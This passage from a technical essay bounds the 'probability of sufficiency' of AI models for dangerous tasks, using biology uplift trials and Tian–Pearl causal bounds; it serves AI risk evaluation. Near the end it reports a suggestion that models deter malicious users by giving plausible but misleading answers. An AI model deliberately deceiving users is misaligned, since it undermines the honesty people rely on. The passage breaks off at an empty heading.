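Luhmann and Ahn (2005), in *The Meaning and Computation of Causal Power*, object that if Cheng's assumptions ever held, every causal power would be 0 or 1. In Population A, access enables 200 of the 900 people who would not complete the task without it, so something presumably distinguishes these 200 from the other 700. The 200 may have a skill that access requires, in which case access works only together with the skill, or the 700 may face an obstacle, in which case a background factor prevents the outcome. Cheng's assumptions seem to exclude both explanations, and without either, access should enable all 900 people or none.

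Cheng and Novick reply that their critics have changed the constraints on what a learner has to work with and ignored the learner's goal. Someone who needs to act cannot wait for a complete list of conditions, but can start with simple assumptions and add to the causal picture while learning more. Novick and Cheng had already described independent influence as a working hypothesis that people keep or drop depending on the evidence.

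This is a fair defence of using the formula, and the contradiction is avoidable. Suppose that access enables everyone with a certain skill to complete the task, that the skill has no effect without access, and that it is equally common among people who would and would not complete the task anyway. The noisy-OR model then holds exactly, and the power of access is the share of people who have the skill. (Powers between 0 and 1 could also arise if the task's outcome were genuinely random.) But this power rises as the skill spreads, so it is not a property of access alone. Luhmann and Ahn's objection therefore counts more against the claim that causal power is constant than against the formula.

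### Do people judge by causal power?

Cheng's theory predicts that people will rate a cause as stronger when the baseline is higher, even if the risk difference is the same. Glymour and Cheng cite experiments from 1996 and 1997 that found this, along with the opposite pattern for preventive causes. Other experiments tested how people respond when the effect always occurs, with or without the cause. Participants who could say they were uncertain tended to do so. Those who had to give a rating placed the cause about midway between "causal" and "not causal". Cheng regards this as a sign of uncertainty, though on such a scale it could also mean a moderate effect.

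Lober and Shanks disputed the evidence in 2000. Buehner, Cheng and Clifford (2003) responded in *From Covariation to Causation* with a full report and further analysis of the study that Lober and Shanks had criticised. According to Buehner, Cheng and Clifford, most researchers in the field accept the formula as a standard for how people should reason, but dispute whether people actually reason that way.

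A test of Cheng's theory needs baselines that are far enough apart to separate causal power from the risk difference. In *Learning about causal relations that change over time* (2025), participants saw 24 episodes in which the effect occurred half of the time with the cause and one time in six without it. The risk difference was 0.33 and causal power was 0.40, so a strength judgment of around 0.36 would fit either measure equally well. That experiment concerned the order of events and did not need to distinguish the two.

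Cummins (2014) writes in *Neural correlates of causal power judgments* that people's estimates of causal power typically diverge from what the theories predict, because beliefs about how a cause works and the way people retrieve knowledge from memory strongly influence their judgments. Two experts with different ideas of how an AI model helps may therefore disagree about its causal power even when they see the same trial results.

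### Other measures of causal strength

*Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (2019) includes a measure that compares the probability of the effect given the cause with its overall probability, rather than with its probability when the cause is absent. It shrinks as the cause becomes more common, because the overall rate then includes more of the cause's own effects. The statistician I. J. Good proposed another measure, which *Consilience in Causation* (2025) describes as the weight of evidence against the cause if the effect does not occur. For a cause that is either present or absent, it is

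$$\log_2 \frac{1 - P(y \mid x')}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

The table applies these measures to two of the examples, supposing that half of each population is exposed.

| Measure | Access in Population A (10% to 30%) | Smoking with asbestos (90% to 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Increase over the overall rate | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Causal power | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Good's measure | 0.36 | 1.00 |

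Access is the stronger cause on the first two measures, and smoking on the other two. Good's measure always ranks causes the same way as causal power, because it equals $-\log_2(1 - q)$. It also makes the strengths of independent causes add up. Good claimed that his measure is the only one that meets certain reasonable requirements, apart from changes of scale that preserve the ranking. Anyone who accepts those requirements therefore has a reason to rank causes by causal power.

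The risk difference also has advantages. It does not depend on any theory of how causes combine, and it multiplies along a chain of steps. In the example of the plan, access raises the share of people with a plan by 25 percentage points, and having a plan raises the completion rate by 50 points. The product is 12.5 points, which is the observed difference in completion. The causal power formula gives 50% for each step, for a product of 25%, but gives 17% when applied to the whole task. Researchers who measure the steps of a long task separately can therefore multiply the risk differences, provided that access affects the outcome only through those steps. The risk difference also gives the number of added cases. Smoking adds 5 cancers per 100 people in the asbestos population, whereas access adds 20 completed tasks per 100 people in Population A, even though smoking has more than twice the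 causal power.

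## What a randomised uplift trial says about sufficiency

A randomised trial of an AI model measures the share of participants who complete the task with access, $p_1$, and the share who complete it without access, $p_0$. Each participant works under only one condition, so these rates do not determine PS exactly. They do put bounds on it, and for hard tasks the bounds are narrow.

### From two rates to an interval

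Suppose that a share $m$ of people are of the prevented type. The difference between the two rates equals the enabled share minus the prevented share, so the enabled share is $p_1 - p_0 + m$. Dividing by the share of people who would fail without access gives

$$PS = \frac{p_1 - p_0 + m}{1 - p_0}$$

Only $m$ is unknown. It cannot be negative. It also cannot exceed $p_0$, because prevented people complete the task without access, or $1 - p_1$, because they fail with it. If the rate with access is the lower of the two, $m$ must at least make up the difference. Putting in the smallest and largest possible values gives

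$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{1 - p_0} \;\le\; PS \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{1 - p_0}$$

Tian and Pearl show that these bounds are sharp. Both invented populations have rates of 30% and 10%, so PS lies between 22% and 33%. Population A is at the lower end and Population B at the upper end.

Monotonicity sets $m$ to zero, which reduces the interval to its lower end. When access raises the completion rate, the lower end is also the formula for causal power. An analyst who assumes monotonicity therefore picks the lowest, and so most reassuring, figure that the trial allows, which is questionable in a safety assessment.

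The baseline largely determines how much the monotonicity assumption matters. When $p_0 \le p_1 \le 1 - p_0$, the width of the interval is $p_0/(1 - p_0)$, which is about 11 percentage points for a baseline of 10% and about one point for a baseline of 1%. If nobody can complete the task without access, monotonicity holds automatically, because there are no successes for access to prevent, and PS equals $p_1$.

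### The case before release

The interval describes PS in a population where access is exogenous. Tian and Pearl show that if people outside the trial have chosen for themselves whether to get access, the two trial rates place no limits on PS. In the version of Population A where 500 people find access for themselves, a trial on a random sample of everyone would still give rates of 30% and 10%. Those rates would give an interval from 22% to 33%, but the true PS there was 12.5%.

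Before a model is released, nobody has access to it, so self-selection cannot bias PS. Tian and Pearl also give a more general formula that combines trial results with observed choices. Setting the share of people with access to zero in that formula gives the interval above.

The participants must still resemble the people who would get access. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable, but it doesn't affect who volunteers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers specify whether their results concern novices or experts, and people who are used to AI or new to it. It treats a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, task and model.

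### Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory as of its publication in February 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to work with the internet alone (76) or with the internet and AI models (77). Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that stand in for parts of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the only laboratory training was in safety.

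The second group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked the first group from using AI tools, including the summaries in search engines. Everyone took the same four-hour course in using AI models before the assignment. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from.

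The primary endpoint was completing all three central tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The largest difference on a single task was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues do not report PS, so the conversions below are calculated here. The rates for the other tasks are worked out from the published differences and ratios.

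| Outcome | With models | Without models | Bounds on PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0% to 5.6% |
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 19% to 100% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 30% to 100% |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0% to 19% |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 7% to 21% |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 4% to 11% |

PS for cell culture could be as high as 100%, but that would require an odd combination of effects. The models would have to enable everyone who would otherwise fail (45% of participants) to succeed, while causing another 31% to fail who would have succeeded without them. If the models caused only 5% of participants to fail in this way, PS would be about 42%.

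The result for the primary endpoint is more useful. Only 5.2% of participants completed the three tasks with models, so the models cannot have enabled more than 5.2% of them to succeed. Dividing by the 93.4% who would fail without models caps the probability of sufficiency at 5.6%. This cap does not require monotonicity, because it holds even if the models misled some participants into failing.

Hong and colleagues write that the low completion rates limit how informative this result is. That is true of the difference between the groups, which they set out to estimate, but the low rate with models is still informative about PS because it caps PS at a low value. They planned the trial expecting 40.4% of participants to succeed with models and 18.8% without, which would have put PS between 27% and 50%. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 27% with models and 12% without, which implies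 a PS between 17% and 31%. The observed cap is far below both ranges.

The upper bound on PS for completing everything is compatible with models giving real help along the way. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. For an intermediate milestone in molecular cloning, the success rates were 28.6% with models and 23.7% without, which puts PS between 6% and 37%, compared with 0–19% for the finished result.

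PS also depends on the deadline. Within the eight weeks, participants with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Someone who would have needed nine weeks without a model and seven with one counts as enabled in this trial, but would finish either way in a longer one. PS could therefore be lower for a patient attacker than for a hurried one, although more time would also let more people finish with models.

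### Adding sampling error

The table uses the observed rates as if they were the true ones. With four successes among 77 people, the true rate with models could easily be twice as high. A rough 95% confidence calculation raises the cap on PS for the primary endpoint from 5.6% to about 14%.

For cell culture, the lower end of 30% has a confidence interval that runs from below zero to about 54%. The upper end was already 100%. Once sampling error is included, the two outcomes compare as follows:

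| Outcome | Bounds from the observed rates | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 0% to 5.6% | 0% to about 14% |
| Cell culture | 30% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

So the outcome with no apparent effect tells a decision-maker something about PS, while the more promising-looking one tells them almost nothing.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded at cell culture with models and 40 of 64 without. Counting only these people raises the lower end of PS to 46%, with a confidence interval from about 3% to 70%. But after being assigned to a group, participants chose whether to keep attending. Those who stayed with a model may differ from those who stayed without one, so randomisation protects this comparison less. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. Their P values for cell culture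 are 0.059 for all participants and 0.025 for the regular attenders, and *Principles and Guidelines* calls for a value below 0.005 before accepting a novel claim about AI.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They conclude that effects larger than 2.6-fold are unlikely. That limit does not by itself cap PS, because PS also depends on the success rate without models. If 6.6% of people succeed without models, multiplying the rate by 2.62 gives a PS between 11% and 19%. If 30% succeed without models, the same multiple gives a PS of at least 69%.

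They caution against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, because models improve and people get better at using them. Either change could raise the success rate among people with access, which would also raise the cap on the probability of sufficiency.

### Why a ratio needs its baseline

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This figure has the same problem. All the tasks were done on a computer, with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, and 47 people with technical training worked on coding and design tasks. As in the laboratory trial, the models dated from mid-2025.

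A ratio of 4.16 is compatible with a model that is almost never sufficient or with one that nearly always is, depending on the baseline. If the baseline is one in 1,000, PS is 0.3% to 0.4%. If the baseline is 5%, PS is 17% to 22%, and if it is 20%, PS is at least 79%.

Zhang and colleagues give the confidence interval around 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) as an interval for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers. Their adjusted accuracies are about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a ratio closer to 3.5, which puts PS between about 13% and 18%. An odds ratio is close to a ratio of rates when the outcome is rare, but the two differ greatly when it is common. At a baseline of 20%, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives a PS between 39% and 64%, well below the 79% above.

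For some tests, Zhang and colleagues report the score of each group, which allows a conversion:

| Test | Without models | With models | Ratio | Bounds on PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 24% to 29% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 34% to 46% |
| Coding task on gene fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 73% to 93% |

The virology questions have the highest ratio but the lowest PS. Ranking the tests by ratio would suggest that the models helped most on virology, but a novice who would otherwise fail was much more likely to succeed with a model's help on the coding task.

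PS has a slightly different meaning for the first two tests, where it is the chance that a model would turn a novice's wrong answer to a question into a right one. It therefore describes answers rather than people. Ten people produced all the answers, about two per question, so the answers are not independent, and an estimate of sampling error based on the number of questions would be too low. The ten people also alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order, which balances ability across the conditions but is not randomisation.

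The coding task had about 15 participants. If each person either passed or failed, the scores would be consistent with one success among six people without models and seven among nine with them. On that reading, the confidence interval for the lower bound on the probability of sufficiency (PS) runs from about 5% to 93%.

On another coding task, nobody in either group scored. Both ends of the estimated interval for PS are zero because nobody with access to models succeeded. But that group had only seven or eight people, so its true success rate could still be as high as about a third.

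The conversion does not work for every test. For the long virology design task, graders awarded points against a list of criteria, and the average scores were 58% without models and 53% with them. These are average scores, not success rates, so calculating PS would require choosing a pass mark and counting how many people in each group reached it.

### What ten participants can show

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

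| Outcome | With ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT | Bounds on PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 50% to 75% |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 50% to 100% |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 33% to 100% |

(The pilot's text counts only one person without ChatGPT who succeeded on the second attempt, but its results table and its own total of three both imply two.)

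Once sampling error is included, all three rows range from 0% to 100%. The choice between them hardly matters statistically, although the first row could be reported as "three times as many" and the others as "one more person". Staff also advised volunteers who got stuck, so the baseline was the internet plus occasional expert help, which a lone attacker would not have.

A study of this size could put only a loose cap on PS. The cap is tightest when nobody with access succeeds, but even if all five people with ChatGPT had failed, a true success rate of up to 45% would have been compatible with that result at the 95% level. For larger groups in which everyone fails, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of people with access. Showing that the success rate is below 5% therefore takes about 60 people with access, all of whom fail, and showing that it is below 1% takes about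 300. Ruling out a PS of one in a million this way would take about three million people.

The pilot report recommends looking at how people fail, which even a small study can show. It also recommends using tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. This is good advice for measuring PS, because a low baseline narrows the interval.

The pilot suggests making tasks harder by adding obstacles, such as mislabelled samples or a time limit, that people without AI might struggle to diagnose. This is riskier because if researchers choose obstacles that an AI model is good at overcoming, they will partly build the PS into the task and then get a narrow interval around it. The obstacles need to be ones that real attackers would face.

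### Could access prevent success?

The lower end of the interval is correct only if monotonicity holds. People's freedom to ignore a model supports monotonicity only if they recognise bad advice before losing time or materials to it, and novices are the least likely to recognise it.

All three studies contain some evidence of bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for molecular cloning. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate as the other group. They also ran fewer internet searches, although both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. A model can therefore reduce someone's chances of success just by keeping them away from a better source.

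On the long design task in Zhang and colleagues' study, people without models did better on three of the six parts, and people with models did better on one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had less to add because every participant received the key scientific paper. During preparations for the Los Alamos pilot, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. ChatGPT o1 seemed to avoid this, but volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down.

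This evidence doesn't identify anyone who would have succeeded without a model and failed because of it. But it makes a prevented share of exactly zero hard to believe, so the lower end is probably too low. The size of the correction depends on the success rate without a model. For cell culture, each percentage point of participants prevented from succeeding adds 2.2 points to PS. For the Virology Capabilities Test, only 5.1% of answers were right without models, so the correction cannot exceed about five points.

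A trial can refute monotonicity if access lowers the success rate by more than chance would explain, either overall or in a group that the researchers defined beforehand. In the laboratory trial, the success rate on the primary endpoint was lower with models, but the difference amounted to only one person. Hong and colleagues also checked whether biology experience, earlier use of AI or reasoning ability changed the effect on cell culture, and found no clear sign that they did. With so few people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest reversal, and even a much larger trial that found none would not establish monotonicity.

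Differences between participants can narrow the interval for PS. Suppose, for illustration, that the weaker half of the cell culture participants succeed 30% of the time without models and 45% with them, and that the stronger half succeed about 81% and 93% of the time. The overall rates are still 55.3% and 68.8%. But the models can turn failure into success for at most 45% of the weaker half and 19% of the stronger half, so the upper end of PS falls from 100% to 72%. Narrowing the interval this way requires measuring ability before the trial. Hong and colleagues gave their reasoning test after eight weeks of different experiences, which could in principle have affected the scores.

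Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but misleading answers may deter a malicious user better than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. A company that adopted this safeguard would be trying to create users of the prevented type, who fail with the model but would have succeeded without it. The causal power formula would then understate how often the model enables the users it fails to mislead.

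### Testing the same person twice

In a crossover trial, each participant works under both conditions in random order. If nothing carried over from the first period to the second, researchers could count the enabled and prevented people directly. They would then know $m$, and the interval for PS would shrink to a single value, apart from sampling error.

Drug trials can leave a gap between periods so that the first drug wears off, but knowledge doesn't wear off in the same way. Suppose everyone in Population A does the same task in both periods of a crossover trial, and those who complete it with the model remember how. In the half of the population that starts with access, the 100 enabled people succeed again without it, so they look as though they would complete the task either way. Only the 100 enabled people in the other half still count as enabled. The apparent PS is therefore 100 out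 of 800, or 12.5%, when the true figure is 22%.

Practice causes the opposite error. In the Los Alamos pilot, four of the five people without ChatGPT failed on their first attempt. Two of those four finished on their second, still without ChatGPT but after advice from staff. If the researchers had given them ChatGPT for the second attempt, it would have looked as if ChatGPT had enabled both to succeed. Using only the first period avoids these problems, but it turns the crossover back into an ordinary trial with the ordinary bounds.

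Giving people a different task of similar difficulty in the second period reduces the problem of memory, though they still pick up general skills. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten people alternated between conditions and worked on different questions each time. This helps in estimating the models' average effect, but because nobody answered the same question under both conditions, the results do not show which wrong answers a model would have corrected.

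Luck also makes crossover results hard to interpret. Suppose everyone has a 30% chance of success with access and a 10% chance without it, and that success on one task is independent of success on the next. A crossover trial would find that 27% of people succeed only with access and 7% only without it. If we treat these outcomes as fixed response types, PS is 30% and monotonicity clearly fails. But the 7% could all be people who had a lucky day without the model and an unlucky one with it. If anyone lucky enough to succeed without the model would also have succeeded with it that same day, the model prevents nobody from succeeding and PS is 22%.

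## What observational data add, alone and combined with a trial

Once an AI model is on the market, researchers can record how often the outcome occurs among people with and without access to it. Such data can cover far more people than a trial. But Tian and Pearl prove that, without exogeneity, the observed frequencies alone are consistent with any value of PS from 0 to 1, even if access never prevents the outcome. Combining these frequencies with trial data can narrow PS to within a few percentage points.

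In a new invented population of 1,000 people, 20% choose to take up access. Of these, 60% complete a harmful task, compared with 5% of the rest.

| | Outcome | No outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| No access | 40 | 760 | 800 |

### Two models that fit the same table

PS concerns the 760 people with neither access nor outcome. In one model, access would help none of them, perhaps because they lack the materials, so PS is 0. In another, all 760 would complete the task if they had access, so PS is 1. The other 240 people can be the same in both models: access enabled the 120, the 80 would fail either way, and the 40 would succeed either way.

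Both models produce exactly the table above. Neither contains anyone of the prevented type, so monotonicity cannot decide between them.

Exogeneity would rule out both. It requires that the 800 people without access would respond to access like the 200 who have it, so 60% of them, or 480, would complete the task with access. If access never prevents the outcome, those 480 include the 40 who already complete the task, and access would enable the other 440. PS is then 440/760, or 58%, which is also what the causal power formula gives for the observed rates.

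Observed frequencies limit PNS, the enabled share of the whole population. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that only people with both access and outcome, or with neither, could be of the enabled type. Here those two groups contain 120 and 760 people, so PNS is between zero and 88%. It also states that the upper limit is most informative when treatment and outcome are strongly aligned. This seems backwards, because strong alignment puts nearly everyone into those two groups and pushes the limit towards 100%.

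### Eight unknown shares

Tian and Pearl turn the problem into a linear programme, which means finding the largest and smallest values of a quantity that obeys a set of linear equations and inequalities. There are four response types, and a person of each type may or may not have access, which makes eight groups of unknown size. The sizes cannot be negative. Each row of the observed data mixes two of the groups:

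| What happened | People | Types they may belong to |
|---|---|---|
| Access, outcome | 120 | enabled, or outcome either way |
| Access, no outcome | 80 | prevented, or outcome neither way |
| No access, outcome | 40 | prevented, or outcome either way |
| No access, no outcome | 760 | enabled, or outcome neither way |

Now suppose researchers run a trial on a random sample of the whole population, including people who would normally seek access and people who would not. In the trial, 30% complete the task with access and 10% without. So 300 of the 1,000 people would complete it if everyone had access, and 100 if nobody did.

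Let $c$ be the number of prevented people among the 40, and $d$ the number of enabled people among the 760. If everyone had access, the people completing the task would be the 120 who already do so with access, the 40 minus the $c$ whom access would prevent, and the $d$ whom it would enable:

$$120 + (40 - c) + d = 300$$

So $d = 140 + c$. Since $c$ is between 0 and 40, $d$ is between 140 and 180, and PS is between 140/760 and 180/760, or 18% to 24%.

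The trial's other result concerns the people who have access. Let $a$ be the number of enabled people among the 120 and $b$ the number of prevented people among the 80. Without access, $120 - a$, $b$ and the 40 would complete the task, so

$$(120 - a) + b + 40 = 100$$

This gives $a = 60 + b$, which puts PN between 50% and 100%. The equation doesn't contain $d$, so the bounds on PS don't depend on the trial's comparison group.

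Six independent equations constrain the eight unknowns, which leaves two numbers, $b$ and $c$, free to vary. Larger problems need a computer. A linear quantity reaches its largest and smallest values at corners of the region that the constraints allow. Tian and Pearl used a program by Alexander Balke that finds formulas for these values by listing the corners of an equivalent problem. The resulting bounds are sharp because the search covers every model that fits the data.

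### The combined bounds

In symbols, the result for PS is

$$\frac{P(y_x) - P(y)}{P(x',y')} \;\le\; PS \;\le\; \frac{P(y_x) - P(x,y)}{P(x',y')}$$

with 0 in place of a negative lower end and 1 in place of an upper end above 1. $P(y_x)$ comes from the trial and the other terms from observation. In the example, the lower end is (0.30 − 0.16)/0.76 and the upper end is (0.30 − 0.12)/0.76.

| Data and assumptions | PS |
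|---|---|
| Observation alone, assuming exogeneity and monotonicity | 58% |
| Trial alone, assuming exogeneity outside the trial | 22% to 33% |
| Trial and observation, assuming neither | 18% to 24% |

These differences arise from the people who sought access. With access, 60% of them complete the task. The average for the whole population with access is 30%, so the rate for the other 800 people would be only 22.5%. Without access, the same reasoning gives 30% for the seekers and 5% for the others. The seekers were therefore better at the task to begin with, and also easier to enable. Access enables at least 60 of the 140 seekers who would fail without it, or 43%. PS concerns the people who did not seek access, and access would enable at most 24% of those who would fail without it.

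If a company extended access to the remaining 800 people, between 140 and 180 of them would newly complete the task. Observational data alone would have given an estimate of 440.

A more direct approach would be to give access to a random sample of the people who lack it and compare them with others who still lack it. In a footnote, Tian and Pearl describe this as the appropriate design. In the example, such a trial would find rates of 22.5% and 5%, and the ordinary bounds for a trial would then give the same 18% to 24% as the combined formula, which works out the trial's result without anyone having run it.

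The combined interval can lie entirely outside the one from the trial. In the version of Population A where 500 people find access for themselves, the interval from the trial alone was 22% to 33%, although the true PS was 12.5%. Adding the observed frequencies changed the interval to 12.5% to 16.7%.

Unless the combined interval is cut off at 0 or 1, its width is $P(x',y)/P(x',y')$, which is five percentage points in the example and nearly zero when the outcome is rare among people without access. Monotonicity sets $c$ to zero and selects the lower end, as it does for a trial alone. Assuming monotonicity therefore makes little difference for rare harms, provided that both kinds of data are available and accurate.

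### Correcting the observational estimate

Under monotonicity, one can also start from the observational figure and subtract the bias. Tian and Pearl give a correction of this kind for PN, and the same algebra for PS leads to

$$PS = \frac{P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')}{1 - P(y \mid x')} - \frac{P(y \mid x) - P(y_x)}{P(x',y')}$$

In the example this is 0.58 − 0.30/0.76, which is again 18%.

The corrections for PN and PS account for different kinds of confounding. The PN correction depends only on how the success rates of seekers and non-seekers would differ without access. Tian and Pearl conclude that analysts of PN need not worry about a link between seeking an exposure and being susceptible to it, contrary to an assumption in some of the literature. That link does matter for PS. Even if seekers and non-seekers had the same success rate without access, the observational estimate of PS would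 be too high if seekers were easier to enable. An analyst who adjusts only for differences in prior skill could miss this bias.

### When people at risk stay away

Confounding can also work in the other direction, making a harmful drug look protective. In Tian and Pearl's invented data for a painkiller, two of 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, compared with 28 of 1,000 who did not. In their invented trial, the death rates were 16 per 1,000 with the drug and 14 per 1,000 without it.

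Consider a patient, Mr. B, who has survived without the drug and is thinking of taking it. The observed death rate among users gives an estimated risk of 0.2%, and the trial gives 1.6%. Tian and Pearl reject both estimates because Mr. B is neither someone who chose the drug nor a random patient. His risk is the probability of sufficiency (PS), which lies between 0.2% and 3.1%.

The upper end is almost twice the trial's figure, but to reach it the drug would have to behave strangely, saving all 28 of the non-users who died. Applying the trial's 16 per 1,000 to the 2,000 observed patients gives 32 deaths if all of them took the drug, and 30 of those would have to come from the 972 survivors who had avoided it. PS depends heavily on whether the drug could save anyone, because if it never prevents death, PS is 0.2%, which happens to match the naive reading of the observed data.

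By contrast, the combined data put PN at exactly 100%, apart from sampling error. The trial implies that 28 of the 2,000 patients would die without the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of them, so the two users who died would have survived without it. The trial alone, under the assumption that patients had not chosen for themselves whether to take the drug, would have shown only that PN is at least 12.5%.

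*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives a similar example with a good outcome. Ann had a headache, took aspirin and recovered. In a large trial, 30% of people recovered with aspirin and 12% without. If Ann's choice to take aspirin is unrelated to how she would respond, the probability that it cured her is between 60% and 100%. Now suppose that, among people free to choose, 12% took no aspirin and recovered. This matches the 12% who would recover without aspirin in the trial, so nobody who chose aspirin would have recovered without it, and the lower bound rises to 100%.

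A small error in the estimates can remove this certainty. Suppose 5% of the observed people took aspirin and recovered. If the true recovery rate without aspirin is 14% instead of 12%, the lower bound drops from 100% to 60%. A comparison group of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so sampling error alone could explain the difference. PS is usually less sensitive to such errors because its denominator is the large group with neither access nor outcome.

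Dawid and colleagues also point out that confounding depends on who is judging. An onlooker might infer from Ann's decision that her headache was severe, but Ann already knew how severe it was. The observed people are a fair guide for the onlooker only if their choices relate to their likely recovery in the same way that Ann's choice relates to hers.

### Checking that the two sources fit together

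The combined bounds assume that the trial and the observations describe the same population, the same kind of access and the same outcome. This assumption has consequences that researchers can check. Tian and Pearl show that the data must satisfy

$$P(x,y) \le P(y_x) \le P(x,y) + P(x')$$

$$P(x',y) \le P(y_{x'}) \le P(x',y) + P(x)$$

In the example, 12% of the population have access and complete the task, and 80% have no access. The completion rate in a trial must therefore be between 12% and 92% with access, and between 4% and 24% without it. The trial's rates of 30% with access and 10% without fall within these ranges. If only 10% had completed the task with access, and chance could not explain the shortfall, the trial would conflict with the observational data. The trial might have used a weaker AI model, for instance, or given participants less time than people have at home.

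Monotonicity adds a further condition:

$$P(y_{x'}) \le P(y) \le P(y_x)$$

This is because giving everyone access could then only raise the current overall rate, and taking it away from everyone could only lower it. In the example, the current rate of 16% lies between the trial's rates of 10% without access and 30% with it. If the trial had instead found 14% with access, the two sources would still be compatible, but at least 20 of the 40 people who now complete the task without access would have to fail if they had it.

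A failed test does not show which assumption is wrong. Tian and Pearl suggest using the test to check monotonicity when the populations are known to match, or to check whether they match when monotonicity is beyond doubt. Passing the test does not prove either assumption. In the example, a model with 100 prevented people ($b = 60$ and $c = 40$) fits the data as well as a model with none.

Comparing the trial with the observational data also tests exogeneity. Exogeneity clearly fails in the example, because 60% of people with access complete the task when they choose access themselves and 30% do when an experimenter assigns it. Even if the rates matched, people who choose access and people who don't could have different mixes of response types. If the people with access were like Population B and the others like Population A, the rates in both sources would be 30% with access and 10% without,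 yet PS would be 22% and the same measure among people with access would be 33%.

The populations must also stay the same over time. Tian and Pearl consider this reasonable for a patient's susceptibility to a drug but less so in economics, where conditions change quickly. Access to AI models is probably closer to the economic case, so data from last year's users may not describe how the remaining people would respond to this year's model.

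### How much narrowing to expect

Confounding makes observational data uninformative about PS on their own, but it also makes them useful when combined with a trial. Shu and Li (2026) explain in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* that if people's choices were unrelated to their response types, the observational data would add nothing to the trial results.

Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data*, ask whether it is worth collecting observational data after a trial. Their results concern PNS. They treat the overall outcome rate $P(y)$ as equally likely to take any value that the trial allows. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the trial's rates with and without access, the expected rise in the lower bound on PNS is

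$$\frac{\min(p_1,\; 1-p_1,\; p_0,\; 1-p_0)^2}{\min(p_1+p_0,\; 2-p_1-p_0)}$$

A similar formula gives the expected fall in the upper bound. Both gains are largest when the two rates are near 50%. For rates of 30% and 10%, the lower bound is expected to rise by 2.5 percentage points and the upper bound to fall by 1.25 points, in an interval 10 points wide. On the same assumptions, the lower bound has a 50% chance of rising and the upper bound a 25% chance of falling.

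Two simulated examples in the paper show how little and how much observational data can add to a trial. In one, a discount on a hybrid car reduces the share of buyers from 90% to 10%. Observational data are expected to raise the lower bound by only one percentage point, so Li and Pearl advise the dealer against an observational study. In the other, 53% of people stay free of a virus with a vaccine and 48% without. The trial alone bounds PNS between 5% and 52%, and adding observed choices narrows this to between 33% and 41%.

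Li and Pearl conclude that the vaccine is effective because it protects at least 33% of people. But it lowers the overall infection rate by only five percentage points, so at least 28% of people would catch the virus only if vaccinated. The example also fails the test for monotonicity, since 48% of people stay uninfected when nobody is vaccinated but only 20% do when people choose for themselves. PNS can therefore be high, and known to within a narrow interval, even when a treatment harms almost as many people as it benefits.

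The expected gains are probably too optimistic as well. The formula for the upper bound separately assumes that all possible values of $P(x,y) + P(x',y')$ are equally likely. When both trial rates are 50%, the trial puts PNS between 0% and 50%. The formulas predict that, on average, the lower bound will rise by 25 points and the upper bound will fall by 25 points. The bounds would then always meet, so observational data would always determine PNS exactly, which is not credible.

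How much observational data narrow PNS is also a poor guide to how much they narrow PS. In the population with 20% take-up, PNS is between 20% and 30% with or without the observed frequencies. By the 2022 paper's standard the frequencies add nothing, but they narrow PS from 0–100% to 18–24%. The trial alone can bound PNS because PNS is a share of the whole population, which the trial covers. PS is a share of the people with neither access nor the outcome, and identifying them requires observational data.

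### How many people the studies need

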